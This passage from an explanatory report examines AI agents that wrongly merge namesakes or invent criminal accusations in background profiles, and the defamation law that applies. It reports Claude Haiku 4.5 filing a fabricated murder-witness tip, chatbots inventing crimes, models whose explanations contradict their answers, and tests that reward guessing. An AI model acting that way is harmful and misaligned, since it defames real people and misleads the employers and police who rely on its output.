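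With the descriptions, Qwen3-8B correctly linked every pair that belonged to one person, but it still merged 13 of the 54 pairs that belonged to two. It had correctly separated ten of those 13 when the researchers gave it the descriptions without names, so adding the names changed its answers. In six of the 13, it treated one name as a form of the other without support. In four, its written explanation described conflicts between the two people's dates, places or roles, but it still answered "same". At least in a small model, then, a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

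Chen and Zhang also swapped the descriptions, so that each name came with facts about someone else, and told the models about the swap. The three GPT-5.6 models mostly abstained. Gemini abstained on at most 6% of the pairs and got about half of them right, no better than chance. An agent that has collected facts about the wrong person is worse off because it gets no such warning.

The near-perfect scores with descriptions are encouraging, but the researchers had already matched each description to the right mention and kept only pairs with independent evidence on both sides. An agent has to do that sorting itself, and a court file without a birth date or address may not contain enough evidence for anyone to do it.

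The researchers also asked the models directly whether two people were the same. Models as good as the four larger ones tested can usually tell two people apart when they are asked to and have the evidence. But a manager who asks for "anything we should worry about" does not ask whether the woman in the news story is the applicant, and the agent may never consider it. Conflation in real profiles therefore probably happens more often because the agent never compares the two people than because it compares them incorrectly.

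### How often agents make the error

Liang and colleagues come closest to a count for agents that search the web. They ran eight downloadable models on difficult search questions and collected 3,288 answers. An automated grader marked about half of them wrong. Annotators examined these failures, kept the 1,243 in which they could identify a decisive error, and assigned each one main cause.

In 141 of the failures, or 11.3%, the agent found a relevant fact but attached it to the wrong target. This category includes mixed-up namesakes, reversed relationships, and facts assigned to the wrong date or book, so conflation of people accounts for only part of it. Another 16.5% of the failures came from relying on a source without verifying it, and the annotators placed the crossword case in this group.

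These are shares of failed runs, so an agent's overall chance of making such an error is lower. The 141 cases are about 4% of all 3,288 answers, although the failures that the annotators set aside may include a few more. The questions were also deliberately obscure, so the figure does not apply to an employer's search for information about a bookkeeping applicant in Ohio. That search might be easier, because the employer already knows who the applicant is, or harder, because a common name can match many other people.

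More searching would not necessarily help. After the decisive error, the agents made an average of 17 more searches and page visits without recovering. All these runs ended in failure, so they can't show how often an agent notices such an error and corrects it. But the comparison between models points the same way. When the models that searched most failed, it was less often because they had missed the evidence and more often because they had mishandled the candidates they found or accepted one that conflicted with the question.

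None of these three experiments measured how often an agent gives a living person someone else's criminal record. Lawsuits and news stories can't be used to calculate the rate either, because they include only people who found out about the error. A direct test would recruit several hundred volunteers with common names and known court histories, have agents profile them, and count the profiles that contain a stranger's case. Lageson and Stewart's New Jersey study did much the same for conventional reports, but a test of agents should also include people who have never been charged.

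## Why language models invent accusations

A model can fabricate a finding about someone, such as Teresa's embezzlement, without mixing in another person's facts as it does in conflation. Researchers call this a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes as a confident answer that isn't true. The term also covers harmless mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth. Most of the research concerns those, but the same causes can produce an invented crime.

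### Facts that appear once or never

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit a model to an enormous collection of text so that its output resembles that text. Models learn spelling almost perfectly because its rules recur millions of times. Birthdays follow no rule, so if someone's date of birth is missing from the collection, a model can't infer it from other people's.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turned this observation into a lower limit on errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Any model that can write statements can also judge whether a statement is true, because it assigns each one a probability, and those above a cut-off can be counted as true. They proved that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge, when half the statements it judges are true and half are random falsehoods. If nothing distinguishes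 the true statements from the false ones, the model judges badly and therefore also writes falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their second result, which extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concerns arbitrary facts. Suppose each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from many possibilities, and the training text contains *N* examples, some of which may say "I don't know". Then, with at least 99% probability,

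err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the whole collection. The model's miscalibration, δ, is how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. A well-calibrated model therefore gives false answers at least about as often as facts appear only once in its training text.

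The number of facts seen only once indicates how many were never seen. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species recorded only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be species new to the log. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday examples appear only once, about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never encountered. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

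A celebrity's conviction appears in thousands of articles, whereas Teresa's career may appear on a single staff page, so a model has to guess at almost any specific fact about her. But the theorem does not predict that the guess will be an accusation. It assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, and "no" is much likelier than "yes" to be the right answer to "Has she been convicted of a crime?" The theorem fits better once the model has started to describe a conviction. The court, year, victim and sentence are all arbitrary details, and the model will fill them in with guesses that are almost certainly wrong.

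### Why further training doesn't stop the guessing

The limit applies to pretrained models, but before releasing a model, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid bluffing. The limit would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know" whenever it was unsure. Such a model would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense but much more useful to an employer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may select the version that guesses more.

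A later version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment that gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

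| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers, so every model would score lower on accuracy. An applicant would still much prefer the safeguard, since a missing sentence in her profile usually does her less harm than a false one.

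The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that any developer rejected a safeguard because of it. Some newer models do abstain more. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, which gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. However, o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. For example, a model is told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with a penalty of three or nine points, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing. In an earlier trial, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it was told to answer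 only if it knew. An employer who adds "report only what you are sure of" to a request can expect fewer inventions, but there will still be some.

Web search reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, which is the correct result for an ordinary applicant with no record, guessing still scores better on these tests than abstaining.

### When a name seems familiar

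Models sometimes decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They found a pattern of internal activity that is on by default and leads to a refusal. A famous name such as Michael Jordan triggered other activity that suppressed the refusal. The invented name Michael Batkin did not trigger that activity, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known name" activity, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

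The signal can also misfire without any interference, because a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he had not written. Apparently his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

This mechanism should protect most private people, whose names are unfamiliar. Teresa Morales may be less protected, because both parts of her name are common and some of her namesakes have probably been in the news. The Anthropic experiments did not test such names, but results for Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss universities, may be relevant. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, report that the models abstained on about 87% of questions about wholly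 invented things. When the questions used new names made by mixing real ones, the smaller model abstained on only 38% and the larger on 29%. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, so familiarity is only one possible explanation.

The Apertus team also trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect hallucinations. Given one hallucinated passage and one sound passage, it would tell which was which about 90% of the time. A model's internal activity can therefore contain evidence that a claim is invented even when the prose sounds certain, but the employer sees only the prose.

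### Requests that assume there is something to find

In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google about its open model Gemma. According to her letter, Gemma responded to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with a claim that during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had accused her of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs and of non-consensual acts. No such accusation existed, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, and said it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions.

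The question was only whether an accusation existed, but it had already introduced the subject. "Find red flags on this applicant" goes further, because it implies that there are some. This matters partly because people tend to write about someone's criminal record when there is one. Suppose 8% of adults have a criminal record, but 90% of web pages that discuss a named person's criminal record are about someone who has one. A model that continues text as those pages do will produce a record far more than 8% of the time. Later training should counteract this tendency, but it also rewards models for completing the task, and an empty list of red flags can look like a failure.

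*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* is about microbes, but it includes a controlled test of how models respond to a false assumption. The researchers asked 57 models about 200 species they had made up, and told the models to answer "NA" if they did not know a species. In about a third of 11,399 answers, the models treated the species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to about 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 nano is one of OpenAI's smallest models, so a model doesn't have to be large to reject a false assumption.

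The Apertus team ran a test much closer to an applicant search. Before releasing the models, they used a two-stage prompt to ask about a fictitious lawsuit involving a private person. The models almost always rejected the premise in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian, included as a language with relatively little training text. An applicant whose profile a model compiles in a less common language may therefore face a greater risk of a false accusation.

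The team also checked whether the models would write a biography that identified a private person but got facts about their life wrong. Results varied widely with the language and the name. The models refused most requests, and their other answers carried disclaimers or were too vague to identify anyone. These results are encouraging, but the team published no rates for either test. On a difficult set of mostly harmless requests, the smaller model refused 82% and the larger one 68%, so some of their apparent caution about private people may be a general reluctance to answer. Neither test compared a neutral request with a demand for red flags, so the size of the effect of such a demand remains unknown.

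A blank form, like a leading question, can prompt a model to invent an accusation. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. Claude's instructions prohibited entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

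Claude sent Philadelphia police a fabricated witness statement about a murder, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The tip identified no suspect, and Claude left the fields for the sender's name and contact details blank. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. Nobody had asked Claude to accuse anyone. The form had a space for information about a murder, and Claude filled it with something plausible. A profile template with an empty "Criminal history" box could invite the same kind of invention, and the false record would be about a named applicant.

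### A real family and an invented murder

Even a neutral question can produce an accusation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian man whose case noyb took up, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT generated a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story correctly included his three sons and his home town, Trondheim. As with a distorted record, an employer who checked these details might then trust the rest.

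The model is unlikely to have confused him with someone else. His name is rare, and noyb searched newspaper archives for a murder that might explain a mix-up but found none. The true details are too specific to be a lucky guess, so the training text probably mentioned his family. Newspapers may describe a private person's children mostly after a crime or an accident, which would make a murder a likely continuation. Outsiders can't confirm this without access to the training text.

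noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, correct the model and pay a fine. By then, ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people, and it no longer described Holmen as a murderer. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, where Holmen could not check or erase it.

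An AI system made a similar accusation against a Utah man named Murray even though it searched the web, if his lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, is correct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* describes the complaint in *Murray v. Alphabet*, which moved to federal court in May 2026. Murray alleges that the AI summary above Google's search results accused him of sex crimes, and that the accusations appeared nowhere else. He says that strangers confronted him in shops, clients canceled contracts, and he faces bankruptcy. He also says that when he told people the accusations were false, many refused to listen or believed Google instead.

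No court has yet tested these claims. If the accusations appeared nowhere else, the software must have invented them. But Murray may have missed a story about a different man, like the one behind Google's false summary about Ashley MacIsaac. Settling the question would require the pages the software used to write the summary.

### How often models guess about people

OpenAI used to publish scores on PersonQA, its test of factual questions about public figures. In April 2025 it reported that its o1 model hallucinated on 16% of the questions, the newer o3 on 33% and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false.

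In the more recent SimpleQA results above, the four models answered between 28% and 47% of the questions incorrectly without the safeguard. These figures can't show whether models have improved since PersonQA, because SimpleQA covers many subjects besides people. Developers have also replaced all four models with stronger ones.

The Apertus models usually declined to answer questions about wholly invented things, but they often answered short factual questions about real things falsely. The smaller model gave a false answer to 72% of these questions and abstained on only 13%, while the larger one gave a false answer to 60% and abstained on only 17%. An applicant is a real person about whom the model knows little, so a test that uses only invented names may make the model look safer than it is.

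These tests show how often models guess when they lack the information, and the same tendency produces an invented conviction when the question is about a crime. The percentages are not rates of false accusations, because most of the errors concern dates, places and similar details, and a model may guess less often about crimes.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Gemma's answer about Blackburn included links, which an employer in a hurry might have taken as proof. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if it wrongly claims that a source supports it. The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". The study points out that this was true only in that the links led to real documents.

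*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows where such errors enter a long report. It examines three open-source systems in which several agents divide the work. Some search the web and summarize what they find, others turn the summaries into notes, and a main agent assembles the final report. The researchers ran 20 tasks on each system and took up to 10 sentences per task from each type of agent. An AI judge then compared each sentence with the material the agent had received.

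Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, the agent that summarized several search results together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. These figures include missing and incomplete citations as well as invented claims. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of the sentences they both assessed.

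The main agent in AI-Q introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations, meaning claims that the material it had received did not fully support. Roughly a quarter of all errors in the final reports were therefore unsupported claims that the main agent had added. In an applicant's profile, the main agent could add a conviction even if the searching agents had correctly reported finding none.

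Hirsch and colleagues also told the main agent not to use information without a citation, and gave it original passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes. With both changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose only about five percentage points.

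## Who answers in law for an invented accusation

If a profile falsely reports that an accounting firm fired Teresa Morales for embezzlement, the FCRA's duty of accuracy helps her only if the profile is a consumer report. Defamation law covers any person or company that damages someone's reputation with a false statement. An American plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm.

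An invented accusation of embezzlement easily meets part of this test. It is false, it would ruin a bookkeeper's reputation, and it refers to Teresa because the profile names her. The statement must also be "published", which in law means communicated to someone else, and an email to one manager is enough.

The remaining elements of defamation are harder to apply to a language model. If the provider warned that its output might be wrong, a court may doubt that a reader would take the accusation as a statement of fact. No employee wrote the accusation or saw it before the reader did, so it is unclear who was at fault. If the reader didn't believe the accusation, it may have done no harm.

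The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The main American rulings on AI output so far concern public figures, so they don't apply directly to an ordinary job applicant.

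### A reader who did not believe the accusation

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the American Enterprise Institute, he received warnings that ChatGPT could not open his link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the case was filed. Tedone (2026) recounts in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary after several failed attempts. The summary accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

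Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason let the case continue in January 2024 without explaining her reasons in detail, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three grounds.

She held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts". This ground depends almost entirely on who the reader was. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He had seen its general disclaimers and its specific warnings about the link and the dates. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. If the reader had been a stranger to Walters, and ChatGPT had searched the web and cited a page, only the general disclaimers would have remained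 of these facts.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, making the company liable for every mistake however careful it was. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and had not rebutted an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading.

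This ground would still apply even if the reader had believed the accusation. The warnings helped OpenAI here too, as evidence of its care, but it mattered more that Walters had not rebutted the company's evidence, which another plaintiff could try to do by bringing an expert.

The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. The lack of harm was largely because Riehl did not believe the accusation and never published it, and nobody acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says it lost customers after a Google AI summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Its lawsuit could test a claim with real losses, but it began with a dispute over which court should hear it. Lambert reports in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the company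 asked in July 2025 to return from federal to state court.

### Starbuck and Keene

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had been convicted of assault, had abused a minor and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. According to Brittain (2025), it argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce hallucinations and could not name anyone who had been misled by them.

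On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She applied Delaware's very low standard for starting a lawsuit, which requires only that success be conceivable. The standard mattered because, to show publication, Starbuck relied partly on a claim generated by Google's own AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its figure. The objection is good, because a model that invents convictions can also invent a user count, but Adams held that she had to assume the figure might be right until the parties had gathered evidence.

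Starbuck has better evidence that people read the accusations. He alleges that two people approached him about accusations they had received from Google's AI, and that one asked whether the accusations were true. Adams did not yet require him to name them, although his lawyer acknowledged that he might have trouble identifying them later.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing evidence of the warnings and of how the reader understood them, whereas she had no evidence of which disclaimers Google's users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's private doubts would therefore have counted for less in Delaware, though a court there could still ask whether a reasonable reader would have shared them.

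The ruling leaves open the most basic question, whether AI output can be defamatory. Adams did not have to decide it because Google assumed, for this motion, that it can be.

In *Keene v. Google*, the accusation arose from a true story. James Keene served 17 months in prison for a marijuana offense, and his time there with a suspected serial killer inspired the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving life without parole, and later said the sentence was for murdering three women. The model had apparently given him the other man's sentence. Copilot made the same kind of error when it described the German court reporter as a criminal, attaching the right name to the wrong role.

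Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). On 14 September, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, ruled on whether to dismiss Keene's defamation suit against Google. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, relaying The Mercury News, reports that he accepted two of Google's arguments, rejected two, and allowed Keene to revise his complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) adds that the judge treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed question of fact, and Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice.

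Both courts have declined to treat a disclaimer as enough to end a case early, but neither has awarded damages or held that a disclaimer is useless. Google could still win both cases the way OpenAI won *Walters*, with evidence of what its users saw and what its employees knew.

### Whose words a summary contains

Google fared worse in Munich, where a court held it liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, one Overview described the alleged scheme and included advice for victims. After the publishers sent Google a formal warning, another search produced much the same text. The publishers swore that they had no connection with the dubious companies, which the model had apparently confused with them.

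Germany's highest civil court treats the operator of an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, because it only helps people find what others have written. The operator generally has to act once someone notifies it of a clear violation. The Munich regional court refused to extend this treatment to Google's AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). It held on 28 May that the overviews are Google's own content, so Google is directly liable for false statements in them and cannot rely on the protection that European law gives to companies hosting other people's material.

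The judges pointed out that the Overviews had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google replied that users know AI is unreliable and can check the links. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court rejected this argument because each Overview read as a complete statement, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also saw a gap in the law if Google were not liable, because a victim could not sue the linked websites for something they had never written and would have nobody else to sue.

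The German case differs from the American ones in its remedy. The Munich court issued a temporary injunction, which German law allows without proof that the defendant was careless. The judges therefore did not need to decide the question of fault on which Walters lost, but a court asked to award damages would have to.

Google announced an appeal but settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court's reasoning. Google's AI had said that a senior doctor left his post because of a criminal allegation, but the allegation came from proceedings against a different man, also a former professor. The doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in August, and Google told him in mid-September that it would do nothing. The court issued its order without first hearing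 Google, which can still challenge it.

A Berlin court had reached the opposite view in June. It treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. That was a trademark case, and the Overviews in it had accurately repeated what other websites said. A summary that adds its own accusation is harder to describe as a search result, so the two outcomes can be reconciled, although the courts' descriptions of the product are incompatible.

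American courts face a similar dispute over Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the statute does not protect content an AI generates, but no court has squarely decided the point. If an agent copies a malicious forum post about Teresa word for word, its provider has a plausible defense under the statute. That defense is weaker if the agent writes that she embezzled when no page says so, because nobody else supplied the accusation.

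### When the accusation is nearly true

Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and X are more difficult because much of what their AI products reported was accurate. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the products allegedly added that a court had agreed. The court had ruled against him only for failing to register his crypto tokens. It refused to rule for him on the fraud claims without a trial because the facts were in dispute, and the case then settled.

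American courts can treat a statement as true even if it gets a detail wrong. They ask whether its gist is true, and whether the exact truth would have left the reader with a noticeably better opinion of the person. Google and X could argue that it would not have. The settlement included a $100,000 penalty and a court order against future violations of two provisions in the antifraud section of the securities laws. A reader who knew this might think nearly as badly of Grybniak as one who read that a court had found him guilty of fraud.

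Grybniak replies that those two provisions cover negligence and require no intent to deceive. His argument about the court is stronger, because an accusation is one party's version of events, while a finding means that a judge or jury has weighed the evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy observes that the output seems true where it attributes the fraud accusation to the Commission and wrong where it adds a court ruling. Newspapers regularly face this sort of claim, so courts have plenty of precedent for it.

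The same test has a clearer result for Teresa's 2023 theft charge. A profile that lists a conviction is false in its gist, because an employer would think much better of her after learning that the court had dismissed the case. If the profile reports the charge accurately but omits the dismissal, she has to argue that the omission created a false impression. If she had instead settled a client's civil claim for missing money, the statement "Morales took client funds" would put her in a position close to Grybniak's.

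### What a warning can excuse

AI companies rely on disclaimers because defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as fact. AEI compares OpenAI's argument with the preacher Jerry Falwell's libel claim over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine, which failed because no sensible reader would have thought the parody described real events.

The comparison to parody is weak. A reader of the parody could tell that all of it was a joke, while someone who asks a chatbot about a job applicant wants a true answer and usually has some reason to expect one. A notice that the answer "may include mistakes" doesn't identify which statements are wrong. A newspaper that printed an invented accusation of embezzlement would not escape liability by adding that some of its articles contain errors, and a person who passes on a false rumor can be liable even if they call it a rumor.

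Disclaimers still deserve some weight, because a warning that makes readers check an accusation prevents harm. But readers may not check. Search Engine Journal cites Pew Research Center research in which users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of the searches that produced a summary. That figure covers searches of every kind, and people may be more careful before they reject an applicant, but it still undermines the assumption that a general notice sends readers to the sources.

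A specific warning is much more useful than a general disclaimer. ChatGPT displayed a message that it could not open the document Riehl wanted summarized, which gave him a reason to distrust that particular summary. In *Erickson*, First Advantage told the Little League that only the name matched, and where to look for more information. An agent could similarly write that it had found a single unsigned post about an embezzlement and no court case, which would give a manager a description of the evidence to act on. If a rule gave a general disclaimer the same protection as a specific warning, providers would have little reason to write anything more specific.

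### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

OpenAI, Google and their competitors know that their models sometimes invent accusations. Cason was right that this knowledge alone can't establish negligence. Every newspaper knows that it will eventually print a false story, and if that knowledge were enough, newspapers would be liable for every error.

A newspaper normally has someone check an accusation of theft before printing it, and a language model's provider does not. The better question is which precautions were available and how burdensome they would have been. A later plaintiff could do more than Walters did on this point by having an expert describe a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The expert could argue that a careful company would have used it at least for accusations of crime, where a missing answer does relatively little harm.

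Goldman's blog raises a different worry about how Cason measured care. Cason compared OpenAI with its own industry, whose standards OpenAI largely sets. A large company might always meet such a standard, while a small one without its resources might fall short. Asking whether the company used a known, affordable safeguard would avoid this problem.

Actual malice requires much more than negligence. Adams explains that a plaintiff has to prove actual malice by the particular people responsible for the statement, since an institution has no state of mind of its own. This is very hard for a model's first false statement about someone, because nobody at the company knows the statement exists until the victim complains.

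### Volokh's proposal that liability follow notice

Eugene Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* bases a proposal on that difference. He argues that once a company learns its model is making a particular false accusation about a named person, it should take reasonable steps to block that accusation. If it doesn't, and the model repeats the accusation, the company has kept publishing something it had good reason to believe was false. Volokh would also let private people who can prove actual losses sue for negligent design.

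The proposal needs no new statute, because courts already treat a refusal to correct a known error as evidence of actual malice. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally that judge-made law can adapt to new technology and that special legislation tends to do harm. *Starbuck* gives this view some support. Starbuck sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and every statement he is suing over came later. Adams held that the letters could help prove actual malice. Keene says he first complained in May 2025 and that Google apologized privately, yet his amended complaint lists false statements as recent as September 2026.

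These cases also show why false accusations are difficult to block. The accusations against Starbuck kept changing, from a nanny's complaint to a riot to a shooting, so a filter for one would not have stopped the next. The accusation against the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac reappeared when a search included a particular town. Google could block every criminal allegation that appears next to a name, but that would also hide true ones, including those about other people with the same name.

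A company can't simply believe every complaint, since people with real convictions have a motive to deny them, so it has to investigate. The Aachen court thought this was feasible, because Google could have compared the answer with its sources or put the doctor's objections to its own AI. Comparing the answer with its sources would expose many conflations and most fabrications. Putting objections to the AI is less reliable, because they can lead a model to retract true statements as well as false ones.

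A notice rule also leaves the first victim of each accusation without a remedy unless negligence law provides one. Blocking a second false answer comes too late for someone who lost a job because of the first, though the rule may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions from curious strangers. People also can't complain about an accusation they don't know about. Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publishers could all search for themselves on Google, but an applicant can't search the profile that an employer bought.

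### A profile with one reader

The reader of a screening profile is in almost the opposite position to Riehl. A manager at the bookkeeping firm knows nothing about Teresa and asks for the profile to decide whether to hire her. If it reports an embezzlement, the manager has little reason to doubt it and a strong reason to act on it. A vendor that sells its profiles as a basis for hiring decisions would also find it awkward to argue that no reasonable employer would believe them. The ground in *Walters* that depended most on the reader would therefore do little to help such a vendor.

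Publication to a single reader is enough in principle, but Teresa may have to prove that the reader read the sentence. Courts presume that a newspaper has readers. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), which Adams cites on this presumption, a tenant's screening report listed him as a possible match to someone on the government's sanctions list. Because there was no evidence that anyone at the property management company had read and understood that part, the Fourth Circuit held that he had not suffered the kind of reputational harm needed to sue in federal court.

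Some products return only a recommendation. If software reads the false embezzlement accusation and the landlord sees only the word "decline", no person has received the accusation, and the recommendation itself looks more like an opinion than a statement of fact. Teresa still loses the apartment, but her defamation claim is probably weaker than if the landlord had seen the full accusation.

She has an easier burden on fault than Starbuck or Keene because, as a private person, she usually has to prove only negligence. The Supreme Court has also made damages easier to recover when a false report concerns a private matter. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting company told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A teenager hired to read court filings had attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the contractor. The justices let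 stand $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the report was not a matter of public concern. A confidential profile of a job applicant is much closer to that credit report than to a public search result about a radio host.

Other rules make Teresa's claim harder to win. Many states protect reports given in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in them, such as an employer, unless the sender abuses the protection. Most states also allow only one to three years to sue for defamation, often counted from when the statement reaches its reader. Some courts start the period later for confidential reports, since the victim could not have known about them, but Teresa can't count on this.

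The employer can be liable as well. Mondaq notes that someone who knowingly repeats a false statement is responsible for spreading it, and discusses whether Riehl would have been liable had he published ChatGPT's output without confirming it. A private plaintiff may need to show only carelessness. If the manager's own agent invents the embezzlement and the manager passes it on to another firm without looking for a source, Teresa can sue the manager's firm over that message. She does not need to show how the model works, because she can easily explain to a jury that the manager never opened the link.

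### The FCRA's partial shield

If the profile is a consumer report, the FCRA gives Teresa the right to accurate information but also restricts the claims she can bring. Section 1681h(e) of Title 15 bars claims "in the nature of defamation, invasion of privacy, or negligence" over certain information. It protects consumer reporting agencies, the businesses that use their reports, and anyone who supplies information to the agencies. Congress required these companies to disclose what they had on people, and in return limited the lawsuits that could follow.

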